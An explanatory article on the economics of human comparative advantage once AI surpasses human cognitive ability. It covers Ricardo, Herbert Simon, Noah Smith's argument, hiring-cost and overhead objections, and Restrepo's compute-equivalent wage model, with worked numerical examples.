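# Human comparative advantage after AI surpasses human cognitive ability

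## The argument and the economic ideas it uses

In the debate about artificial intelligence, human comparative advantage is the idea that people can still earn a living after machines become better than they are at thinking. It responds to the worry that employers will have little reason to pay people, most of whom live off wages, if machines can do the same work for less. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to other ones, but a machine that matches human intelligence in every area could presumably learn those too.

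There are two replies to this, and people often run them together.

The strict reply is that people would keep paid work even if machines were better than them at every job, because machine capacity is limited and its owners will put it to the most valuable uses, which leaves other work for people. The economics blogger Noah Smith made the best-known version of this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), where he says outright that AI may one day beat humans at every conceivable task.

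The looser reply is that humans will keep an advantage in some capacity other than intelligence. Schneier on Security's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) argues that the more accurate machine should answer questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, but that people should judge what is right to do. Grinnell College's *Humans, AI, and the Long Horizon* points to empathy, moral judgement and cultural context. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called technical problem-solving a "commodity" in an interview quoted in Coachella Valley Weekly's *The human advantage over AI*, and reserved the word "smart" for people who combine technical skill with empathy and a sense of what is left unsaid. Other versions cite manual skill, legal responsibility, or simply being human.

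The looser reply requires that people be better than machines at something, or at least that customers prefer them, while the strict reply requires neither. Either reply could be true even if the other is false. Smith complains that technologists wrongly hear him as claiming that humans will always do some things better.

### Comparative advantage, from wine to computers

A restaurant has a chef and a helper. In an hour, the chef can cook 20 meals or wash 100 plates, and the helper can cook 5 meals or wash 50 plates. The chef has an *absolute advantage* in both jobs, meaning she can produce more than the helper with the same input, here an hour of work.

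The *opportunity cost* of using a resource for something is the value of the best alternative given up. An hour of the chef's time at the sink costs the restaurant 20 meals, so each clean plate costs a fifth of a meal. When the helper washes, each plate costs a tenth of a meal. The helper therefore has a *comparative advantage* in washing plates, meaning that he can produce them at a lower opportunity cost than the chef, even though he is worse at it in absolute terms. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, as Smith stresses. (The exception is a worker who is worse by exactly the same proportion at everything, which hardly ever happens.)

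The economist David Ricardo made the principle famous in 1817, when he used it to explain trade between countries. In the chapter *On Foreign Trade* of his book on political economy, he supposed that making a quantity of cloth took the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and that making a quantity of wine took 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, but both countries gain if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine. England uses the labour of 100 men to get wine that would have taken 120 to make at home, and Portugal uses the labour of 80 to get cloth that would have taken 90.

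Ricardo's case for trading English cloth for Portuguese wine depends on capital not moving easily between countries, a condition that summaries often omit. If capital did move easily, he wrote, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would gain from moving England's capital and labour to Portugal and making both goods there. The corresponding question for AI is whether the resources that now support human workers can be used to build and run more machines instead.

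Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, applied the principle of comparative advantage to computers as early as 1960. Langlois (2002) retells his argument in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon expected that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation, but he still expected people to have jobs. He reasoned that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, a firm will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling staff grievances, the executives will handle the grievances. Simon's forecast about the machines was decades too early,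 but the economic argument does not depend on the date. A contributor to The New York Review of Books in the 1960s reported that Simon described himself as a technological radical and an economic conservative.

Langlois took a position between the two replies. He expected people to concentrate in work that requires judgement in unexpected situations, or perception and movement. His reasons were economic and did not depend on what the limits of AI turned out to be.

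The idea was far from new when Smith published his essay in March 2024. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, citing a 1965 book by Simon, already describes it as the standard rebuttal to people who fear replacement by machines. Smith brought it to the engineers and investors who were building AI, and identified the scarce resource. The binding constraint on people is time, according to both Smith and Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*. Smith argues that AI is instead constrained by *compute*, the computing capacity available to run it, measured in operations per second. Many readers took the essay as a promise that there would always be good jobs. When Smith reposted it in 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion, he added a preface saying that he had only claimed such a future was possible.

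### Wages, shares and substitutes

Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but not what anyone earns, so the debate uses a few more terms to explain pay.

The *marginal product of labour* is the extra output from one more unit of human work, and in a competitive market the wage equals its value. If a second waiter lets a restaurant serve 12 more meals an evening, the owner will pay the waiter up to what those meals bring in after the cost of ingredients. The *labour share* is the fraction of total income paid as wages. If the restaurant has $1,000 of income after paying for ingredients and pays its staff $600, its labour share is 60%.

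Two inputs are *gross complements* if output hits a ceiling when only one of them grows. If a kitchen with two stoves keeps hiring cooks, at some point the number of dinners stops rising. Inputs are *gross substitutes* if there is no such ceiling, as when a restaurant can clean ever more plates by buying more dishwashing machines, with the same one person at the sink. *Perfect substitutes* are the extreme case, where inputs can replace each other at a fixed rate however much of each a producer uses. For example, two one-litre cartons of milk can always replace one two-litre carton.

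Much of the disagreement about pay is over whether people and AI are gross complements or perfect substitutes. If they are gross complements, a large increase in the number of machines makes human work scarce and expensive. If they are perfect substitutes, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when a producer multiplies all the inputs it can expand by the same factor. If a restaurant doubles its cooks, stoves and tables and serves twice as many dinners, it has constant returns. If its dining room cannot grow, doubling everything else produces less than twice as many dinners, and returns are decreasing. The same distinction applies to an economy, which can build more chips and robots but cannot build more land.

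### What each form assumes

Five premises do most of the work.

1. Machine capacity is scarce. There is never enough of it for every use that would be worth something. In his 2026 preface Smith is more exact: the limit has to be one that binds AI and does not bind people, such as a shortage of compute or a legal restriction on data centres.
2. Dealing with humans is cheap. Someone has to find a worker, explain the job, wait for the result and check it, and all that must cost less than the worker adds. Readers of the blog Second Thoughts argued over this one. One side raised lower-quality work and the overhead of dealing with people, and the other answered that AI's better uses would price it out of the job anyway.
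3. People keep access to land and energy. They need food, housing and heat, and the owners of machines can bid for the same land and the same power.
4. Human and machine work complement each other, so that more machine output makes an hour of human work worth more.
5. Some demand is for humans as such. Chess engines play far better than the best players and cost much less to run, yet, as a reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out, top players still have jobs.

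The strict form rests on scarce capacity, cheap dealings and access to land and energy. It can do without complementary work if the claim is only that some job remains, but complementarity is the most direct route to the claim that the job pays better and better. (Smith's route is a variant: a society that AI has made very rich will pay a lot for whatever people still do.)

The looser form of the argument assumes that machines lack some human capacity, or that customers will not accept it from them, and that work using this capacity gains value as intelligence gets cheaper. It does not require compute to be scarce. If machines acquire the capacity, the argument can still rely on demand for humans as such. It also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that there will be enough of this work for everyone who must live by it. An empathetic engineer with good foresight may do very well,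 but that is little evidence about the prospects of the average clerk.

### What "human-level" means

Both replies assume machines that match or exceed people, but people in the field mean quite different things by that. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison found that this wording had not changed since at least March 2019. The definition is about work, and its terms "most" and "economically valuable" are imprecise.

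*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the kind of cognitive battery that psychologists give to people, scored from 0 to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts such definitions into families, notes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were "jagged" on this test, strong on knowledge and weak on storing long-term memories. It also notes that the test leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue a goal without someone prompting each step.

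Some people think AI has already crossed this threshold. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser shows how far the term's meaning has drifted. People now confuse generality with level of intelligence, which are separate dimensions. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task.

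For wages, the important distinction is between AI matching humans at thinking and AI matching them at all work. A system could get full marks on every cognitive test and still be unable to change a bandage, because it has no hands. It might answer any question put to it but be unable to run a building site for six months. A hospital may not be allowed to let it sign prescriptions, and some patients will want a person regardless. Test scores also don't measure what the system costs to run or how many copies the world's chips can support. A system that fails the tests can still put many people out of work if their jobs don't require the abilities it lacks.

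Whether AI can do most tasks or all of them also makes a large difference to wages. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Smith discusses on Noahpinion, wages rise steeply as long as a few tasks remain that only people can do, and drop sharply when machines can do the last one. From here on, AGI means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, unless an author means something narrower.

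Superintelligence is AI beyond the human level, though there is no agreed threshold for how far beyond. Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treat it as a matter of degree. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This is again a measure of cognition, and a poor guide to ability at physical work such as plumbing. In the strict argument, superintelligence increases the machines' absolute advantage but does not by itself remove anyone's comparative advantage.

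### Three questions about work and pay

Comparative advantage bears most directly on whether people will have any paid work at all. If hiring a person is worthwhile at some wage, there is a job at that wage, though a minimum wage or the cost of getting to work can rule it out.

Will pay rise or fall? Here comparative advantage alone gives no answer. Simon had a result on this as well, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) dug out of his 1965 book: new technology can only raise real wages, provided that the interest rate stays constant and labour is the only input in fixed supply. People often take a falling labour share as proof of falling pay, and it is no such thing. Suppose total output grows from 100 to 10,000 while the labour share drops from 60% to 2%:

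60% × 100 = 60, and 2% × 10,000 = 200.

The labour share has fallen to a thirtieth of what it was, but the average wage has more than tripled with the same number of workers.

The *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. A wage can rise and still fall below subsistence if the price of food rises faster. Suppose that in the same example food becomes five times as expensive relative to everything else. The wage bill of 200 now buys as much food as 40 did before, a third less than the workers could afford when they earned 60. Pay can also halve and stay well above subsistence if it starts high enough.

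Simon raised the case of horses, whose numbers depended on the market and soon fell when demand for them did. The number of people does not adjust like that, so if demand for their work collapsed, they would need something else to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* distinguishes wages from welfare for this reason. People whose work no longer pays enough to live on could still live well on dividends, government support or charity.

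## How people can be hired by machines that are better at everything

Smith illustrates this on Noahpinion with a doctor's appointment. Suppose that a fixed amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200 of value in the same time. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment produces $1,000 less than it could have. The human doctor gives up much less by seeing the patient, because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth as much. It is therefore best for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at the doctor's work.

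This depends on enough engineering remaining to be done. Each extra project is presumably worth slightly less than the last, and once the next one is worth less than $1,000, some of the compute will move to medicine. Smith expects demand for AI's best uses to keep growing as society gets richer, so that compute always has a more valuable use than the least valuable jobs. His example also doesn't specify the doctor's pay, though nobody will pay her more than $200 for an appointment worth $200.

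### The hiring rule

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, turns the idea into a rule that includes prices. A person will do task j whenever

w / L(j) < c / A(j).

Here w is the wage for an hour of human work, and L(j) is how much of the task a person gets done in that hour. The price of a unit of compute, such as enough to run an AI for an hour, is c, and A(j) is how much of the task the AI gets done with it. Each side is the cost of one unit of finished work. A translator who earns $30 an hour and finishes 3 pages costs $10 a page. If an hour of AI costs $500 and produces 40 pages, it costs $12.50 a page, and the translator keeps the job despite being thirteen times slower.

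Firms already choose people over more productive machines when people cost less. Daniel Susskind points out in *What will remain for people to do* that some robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but a human cleaner costs so much less that it makes sense to stick with the cleaner.

Rearranging the rule gives a ceiling on what an employer will pay:

w < c × L(j) / A(j).

For the translator, this is $500 × 3/40, or $37.50. As long as compute costs something and the person can do something useful, the right-hand side is above zero, so there is always some wage at which hiring the person costs less than running the machine. Hendrickson applies this to an economy with only two tasks, where two people already do both. He argues that a newcomer called Chris can still find work because wages adjust, even if Chris's opportunity cost is no lower than theirs in either task. A common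 mistake is to conclude that there is nothing left for Chris to do.

The same applies to everyone if AI improves at every task at once. Employers want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper option for some tasks. Hendrickson argues that adding more AI agents does not prevent this, because the agents all need compute and bid up its price. If the AI in the example doubles its speed to 80 pages an hour and compute still costs $500, the translator's ceiling drops to $18.75, but it returns to $37.50 if the price of compute also doubles.

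Comparative advantage guarantees that people can be hired, but only if their pay can fall as far as necessary. Hendrickson concedes that it could fall to subsistence, in which case comparative advantage would be "hardly something to hang one's hat on".

Economists' models of automation arrange all the tasks in an economy along a line, with a cut-off between the tasks that machines do and the tasks that people do. The position of the cut-off depends on how productive machines and people are and what each costs. Susskind notes that the mathematics is identical to that of a standard 1977 trade model, with machines and workers in place of the two countries and tasks in place of the goods. As AI improves, the cut-off moves and people keep fewer tasks. It does not have to reach the end of the line, even when machines are better than people at everything, because leaving people idle would waste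 a resource that can still produce something.

### A worked example

The rule takes the wage and the price of compute as given. A toy economy with two goods shows where they come from. An hour of human work makes either 1 unit of good A or 2 units of good B. An hour of AI work makes either 100 units of A or 50 units of B, so the AI is 100 times as productive as the person at A and 25 times at B.

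Suppose AI is plentiful enough to make some of both goods. An hour of AI can produce 100 A or 50 B, so its opportunity cost sets the price of 1 B at 2 A. If B sold for more, the owners of AI would switch to making B until the price fell, and if it sold for less, they would switch away from it. A person can make either 1 A an hour or 2 B, which sell for 4 A. People therefore make B, and employers who compete for workers pay them 4 A an hour. Hendrickson's ceiling gives the same figure, because an hour of AI costs the 100 A it could have produced and a person makes 2/50 as much B in an hour, so the ceiling is 100 × 2/50 = 4 A.

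Now suppose the AI gets better at B but not at A. The last column of the table gives the hourly pay, in baskets of 1 A and 1 B, of someone who wants equal amounts of both goods.

| AI's hourly output if it makes B | Price of 1 B | What people make | Hourly pay in A | Hourly pay in B | Hourly pay in baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 A | B | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1 A | B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
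| 200 | 0.5 A | either | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.25 A | A | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |

When the AI can make 100 B an hour, a worker's pay in terms of A halves. The worker still makes 2 B an hour, but each B buys half as much A as before. At 200 B, a person earns the same making either good. At 400 B, the AI has become relatively better at B than at A, so people switch to A and earn 1 A an hour, which now buys 4 B.

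Whether the worker is better off at the end depends on what they buy. Someone who buys only A can afford a quarter as much as at the start, while someone who buys only B can afford twice as much. Someone who wants equal amounts of A and B first loses half their pay, then regains some of it. However good the AI gets at B, that person's pay never exceeds one basket an hour, because the A in each basket still costs 1 A.

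In this economy, workers' pay falls as the AI improves from 50 to 200 B and rises only after that. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could benefit workers only if it vastly outperforms them.

Human pay does not change here if the AI gets better at everything by the same factor. Hendrickson makes the point with two gardeners. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Adam then finds a technology that makes him ten times as productive at both. He can now grow more of either than Betty can, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, while she gives up only 2, so she should keep growing the bananas. In the same way, an AI that could make 1,000 A or 500 B an hour would leave the price of B at 2 A and the human wage at 4 A.

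The number of AIs does not change what a human hour is worth either, provided that they already make both goods. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that shows how ten people and ten AIs would divide up work. Simon Lermen objects in *Comparative advantage and AI* that "you can just spin up as many AGIs as you want". But if the amount of AI in the toy economy doubles, the machines' output doubles and a human hour is still worth 4 A. The human share of income does shrink. With 1,000 hours of AI work for each hour of human work, people earn about 0.004% of the total.

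Lermen's objection is stronger in an economy where people need something besides their own time. The workers in the toy model need no land, power or food. If workers do need them, a growing population of machines may need the same resources, which can raise the prices people pay.

### What does not follow

Comparative advantage doesn't determine a particular wage. People earned 4 A an hour in the first row of the table because AI was making some of the B, which set the price of B at 2 A. If there were less AI, it might make only A and leave all of the B to people. The price of B could then settle anywhere between half an A and 2 A. Below that range, people would switch to making A, and above it, the AI's owners would start making B. Hourly pay would be between 1 A and 4 A, depending on how much buyers wanted B. Workers therefore do best when AI is abundant, just as a small country does well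 when it trades at a giant neighbour's prices.

The theorem shows that there is a gain to share but, as Econlib notes, not who gets it. *Why I’m worried about job loss* adds that the theorem doesn't determine the number of jobs either, and that people could keep a comparative advantage even during mass displacement and a collapse in wages.

People can have a comparative advantage and still be paid terribly, even without advanced AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that around a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and that a billion people there cannot afford a healthy diet. Every one of them has a comparative advantage in something. In rich countries, some people with cognitive disabilities can produce work worth only a fraction of the minimum wage, so firms that must pay the minimum will not hire them. The essay argues that everyone would be in that position compared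 with a sufficiently capable AI.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee stable occupations either. In the table, people moved from B to A because the AI got better at B, and if it later caught up at A they would have to move back. The example assumes they can switch instantly and at no cost, but real workers have mortgages and can take ten years to train. Smith himself worries that AI might replace human doctors for a decade, until its compute was needed for more valuable work, and that medical schools would have declined by the time human doctors were needed again.

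Both sides can gain from trade even if only one of them specialises completely. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia, which is better at making both, needs 26 hours of work to do it alone, and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia still makes the other 15 hot dogs it wants.

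People can therefore find jobs even in work that AI also does. In the first row of the table, people make B alongside machines that make it twenty-five times as fast, and each unit sells for the same price whether a person or a machine made it.

### What a person could make alone

Pay in the table never falls below 1 A or 2 B an hour, which is what the person could produce without trading with anyone. If an employer offered less, the worker could produce more by working alone.

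A worker can stay above this floor and still be worse off than before. For example, a worker whose pay drops from 4 A to 1 A has lost three quarters of it, measured in A, without falling below the floor. The floor holds only if the worker is free to leave and has an alternative.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces this condition back to Ricardo. In his story, either country can refuse to trade and live on its own cloth and wine, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be without trade. The essay then imagines an England whose dictator has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still assign the Portuguese to the work in which they had a comparative advantage, because that is efficient. But whether the Portuguese gained from it would depend on the dictator, since their alternative to taking part would be death rather than self-sufficiency. Horses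 were in much the same position, because they never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out.

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. A horse can have a comparative advantage in pulling carts and still earn too little to pay for its hay.

The floor on a person's income is what she could produce alone, which for most people today is very little. A clerk in a rented flat, for example, has no field, seed or tools. She lives well because she trades with other people. If those people start buying from machines instead, she can lose nearly all her income, and this is consistent with Ricardo's theory. Susskind has built models in which wages fall to zero as workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, even though they still have the comparative advantage in all of those tasks. A farmer who owns her land is better placed, as long as she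 can keep it.

### The cost of dealing with people

The calculation so far has assumed that hiring someone takes no effort. In the first row of the table, an employer pays 4 A for an hour of work that yields 2 B. The AI could make those 2 B in 2.4 minutes, and that time is also worth 4 A. Hiring the person therefore costs the employer as much as using the AI, so any added cost of dealing with the person has to come out of the wage.

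If each human hour takes one minute of AI time for instructions and checking, the employer gives up 1.67 A and can pay at most 2.33 A. At 2.4 minutes, the employer can pay nothing. A person who wants A and can make 1 A an hour at home will quit when the overhead reaches 1.8 minutes.

In general, a person is worth hiring only if dealing with them takes the AI less time than doing the job. This is true whatever the price of compute, because an hour of the AI's time costs the same whether it supervises someone or does the job itself. Having more valuable uses for the AI's time is therefore not enough to make hiring a person worthwhile.

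Equal improvement at everything was harmless to Betty and left the toy workers' wage at 4 A an hour, but the overhead changes this. An AI that is ten times as productive at both goods can make 2 B in about 14 seconds, so hiring a person is worthwhile only if each hour of their work takes no more than about 14 seconds of the AI's attention.

A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says that monitoring, testing, lower quality and longer delays would use up the time an AI saves by hiring a human. Errors alone could use it up. If one human hour in a hundred contains a mistake that takes the AI four hours to fix, the AI loses an average of 2.4 minutes per human hour, which is the whole wage. Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, points out that where one failed component destroys the value of all the others, the relevant number is the cost per working unit. He also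 notes that a human is not worth paying if the human and AI together produce only slightly more than the AI alone.

Differences in quality also complicate the arithmetic because more work can't always make up for worse work. Smith's doctor is a fifth as valuable as the AI, so the hiring rule treats five of her appointments as equal to one of the AI's. That may be roughly right for flu jabs, but a patient with a rare cancer would rather have one correct diagnosis than five guesses.

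Slowness matters when other work has to wait. In the toy economy a person takes half an hour to make 1 B and the AI takes 72 seconds. If the B goes into a warehouse, nobody minds. If it is a part that a thousand machines need before they can continue, the delay costs far more than the part. Then there is the law. An employer may have to pay for a worker's injuries, or for the damage when a worker leaks a customer's data. (The law can also favour people, where it insists that a human sign off on something.)

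Help can be worth less than nothing. The same commenter imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, and asks at what price one should accept. Another commenter replied that negative value falls outside the theory of comparative advantage. That is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because the theory assumes that an extra worker adds something, and whether people would add anything to an advanced AI's work is the point in dispute.

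Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly compares humans to a moody seven-year-old. No office or high-tech factory would hire the child, he argues, and most would pay to keep him out, because he would only mess things up. If the law allowed him to start his own company, it would never be more than a lemonade stand. Byrnes expects all humans to be in this position in a world of advanced autonomous AI.

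One reader doubted that this was why nobody hires children, since most seven-year-olds could stock shelves or do small cleaning jobs. History supports that doubt, as British textile mills in the early nineteenth century employed children of that age for profit, giving them simple, repetitive work that an overseer could check at a glance. Byrnes's comparison is strongest for jobs inside a fast and complicated organisation, where everyone's work depends on everyone else's. It is weaker for people who make something separately and sell it, because a buyer of apples does not have to supervise the orchard. Even the lemonade stand earns some income, though too little to support a family.

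Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want and they couldn't keep to an agreement, even though their work would be useful to us. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Ants could also get inside pipes and find leaks in walls. People who expect AI to have no use for us sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants, but AI will be able to talk to us.

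Lermen is not persuaded. He says an ant could not understand a new assignment even if it had a language, and people might be just as unable to grasp what a superintelligence wanted from them. Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people cannot, whereas at some point there may be nothing that people can do and AI cannot. But unlike ants, people can follow instructions for a job they have never done before, which matters a lot for the overhead. A superintelligence would not need to explain its whole plan to get a room painted.

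AI could also make hiring and managing people much cheaper. It can translate, write clear instructions, match workers to jobs and check the results, work that now takes up expensive managers' time. The same computers can serve other users while a worker reads or thinks, so an hour-long conversation may need only a few seconds of compute. The supervisor also doesn't have to be the most capable system available. If a smaller model could manage people with a tenth of the compute, the allowance in the example would rise from 2.4 minutes to 24.

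Whether this is enough depends on which falls faster, the effort of supervising a person or the effort of doing the job without one. Some of the effort of supervision will be hard to remove, because people will still read at human speed and checking work can take nearly as long as doing it. Methods that make human workers easier to manage will often work on robots too.

### Building more machines instead

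Even if all of these costs were zero, employing people would still use resources that could go into more AI. This was Steve Newman's biggest concern in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, where he published the emails he and Smith exchanged in March 2024. Newman had already raised the problems of quality and overhead, and had added that people would struggle to adapt as their jobs kept changing.

Newman asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth, and to explain why it would feed, clothe and house inefficient workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, the materials used to maintain people's houses could become robots, and the electricity that lights those houses could power the construction. People may be useful in the short run, while compute is limited. Over a longer period, Newman argued, the largest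 opportunity cost is failing to build more factories.

Ricardo's case depended on capital staying in England, and Newman doubts that anything will similarly keep resources in human hands.

Smith did not dispute the logic. He compared the overlord to a familiar classroom example in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. He returned to his condition that something must limit compute specifically, and thought the rising cost of chip factories might be such a limit. Newman answered that the world could still afford to keep building factories, if necessary by building the previous generation, and Smith agreed.

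Smith and Newman eventually agreed that if nature limits how efficiently resources can turn into more AI, there should be plenty of work for people. Governments could get the same result with an artificial limit, for example on the energy that goes to data centres. Failing that, they could share out the wealth so that people would not need jobs. Without any of these three, a potentially large part of the population would be destitute. Smith added that mass destitution would also require AI to replace human skills of every kind. Newman agreed but did not expect any serious natural limit to appear.

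## What human work is worth when computing power can replace it

Smith's argument depends on a shortage of compute, which limits machines but not people. A Noahpinion reader asked whether the argument would still hold if compute became exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that it would hold however abundant compute became, because a society with more AI is richer and bids up the price of whatever AI does best. The opportunity cost of using AI for anything else therefore rises "without limit". If output reached $10 million per person, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

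Smith is right that compute has an opportunity cost as long as someone has to choose where to use it. But human pay can keep rising in this way only if each unit of compute keeps becoming more valuable, and a richer society does not guarantee that.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what people would earn if computers could do all valuable work. The latest version, from October 2025, is a chapter for a book on the economics of transformative AI, and the draft's publisher still labels it preliminary.

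In his model, people and computers can both do any task, and their work adds up:

work done = L + Q / α.

L is the human labour used in the task, and Q is the compute. The replication cost, α, is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If matching a day of an accountant's work takes 50 units of compute, three accountants and 100 units of compute can do as much in a day as five accountants. The economy's output depends on how much of each task gets done, with constant returns to scale.

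Restrepo makes two main assumptions. The first is that the world develops AGI, which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. The compute needed to replicate human work on any task eventually settles at a finite amount, though it may be so large that nobody bothers to automate the task. He counts the machines needed for physical work as part of compute, and argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. The second assumption is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

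He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work*, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity without holding back growth. He suggests this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. People would miss these if they became scarcer, but the rest of the economy could still grow.

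Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean a task that growth will always require, whether a person or AI does it. Economists often use the word for a small step in today's production that still needs a person, such as giving an AI a bank account number. Benzell and Fradkin say in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, that the word confused some of Restrepo's colleagues.

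### Why AI takes over the bottlenecks

Restrepo rejects the idea that AI and people should divide bottleneck work between them, though Ricardo's principle seems to imply it. In the slides for his talk, *We Wont Be Missed*, he asks what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be.

Suppose a dinner consists of one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine. A person can make one loaf or one bottle a day. Machines use 2 units of compute to make a loaf and 8 to make a bottle. Ten people without machines can make five dinners a day, or half a dinner each.

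With 20 units of compute, the machines in this economy can make ten loaves while the people make ten bottles of wine, the division of labour Ricardo would recommend. But ten people cannot make more than ten bottles, so using more compute on bread would add no dinners. The machines have to start making wine to produce an eleventh dinner, even though people have the comparative advantage in it.

The same goes for any bottleneck. If only people did the work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would eventually become valuable enough to automate. People may continue to do bottleneck work alongside machines, but only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

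Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory allows for this. In the previous section's table, too, AI made some of both goods and so set their prices.

### The compute-equivalent wage

Once machines make both bread and wine, each extra dinner takes 10 units of compute, so a unit of compute is worth a tenth of a dinner. A person who makes a bottle of wine frees the 8 units a machine would have needed, enough for 0.8 dinners. A person who bakes a loaf frees only 2 units, enough for 0.2 dinners. People therefore make wine, and competing employers pay them 0.8 dinners a day.

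The general result follows in the same way. When machines do some of every task, a day of human work on a task has the same effect as α more units of compute. All human work can then go into one pool with the machines' compute, and with constant returns, output is proportional to the pool:

output = A × (Q + C).

Here Q is the economy's total compute, and A is the output that one more unit of it produces. C is everyone's compute-equivalent added together. A person's compute-equivalent is the amount of compute needed to replicate their work, at whichever task they can do that takes machines the most compute. In the example, A is 0.1, each person's compute-equivalent is 8, and C is 80. Each worker's pay is the output that their work adds:

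W = A × compute-equivalent.

The table shows what happens to the ten people as compute grows, if machines can make both goods from the start.

| Units of compute | Dinners a day | Value of one more unit of compute, in dinners | Daily pay per person, in dinners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 108 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | 10,008 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08% |

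Pay rises at first, because machines take over the baking and leave people free to make wine, but then it levels off. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 units of compute makes the economy more than ninety times as productive but does not raise wages.

As in the previous section's example, pay stays the same if AI improves at everything by the same factor. But if better algorithms reduce only the computing power needed for wine, from 8 units to 2, pay drops to half a dinner. In practice, the cost of running AI has fallen quickly and unevenly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

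The model also leaves out the cost of dealing with people, which would again have to come out of the wage. Fradkin doubts that people could make a positive contribution to any work that machines can scale up, and asks what a human would do in an automated chip factory.

### Why supplementary work has a ceiling too

Restrepo shows that pay can't keep rising even in work that machines leave alone. Suppose some people in the dinner economy can only sing, and matching a day of singing takes 5 units of compute, which could otherwise make half a dinner. If singers earned more than half a dinner a day, someone would move compute from dinners to singing and undercut them. They will earn less than this if there are many of them relative to demand.

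The work stays human because it pays too little to be worth automating. Fortune (2026) presents Restrepo's paper as an argument that most jobs won't be automated because they aren't important enough. Restrepo makes a weaker claim, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Restrepo also says that such work may offer continuity but not rising wages, so someone in this economy could keep the same job for life without ever getting a real raise.

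### Does compute become more valuable?

Smith expects compute's opportunity cost to rise forever. But in Restrepo's model, once the replication costs have settled, the value of an additional unit of compute falls and then levels off at A. In the table, it falls from 0.25 dinners to 0.1.

They disagree because Smith counts the extra demand that AI creates but not the extra supply. A richer society wants more of whatever AI does best, but it is richer because it has more AI, which can produce more of those same things. With constant returns, supply keeps pace with demand and the price doesn't change. Smith's doctor can charge $2,000 only if the compute that could replace her would produce at least $2,000 worth of something else, and having richer patients doesn't guarantee that it would.

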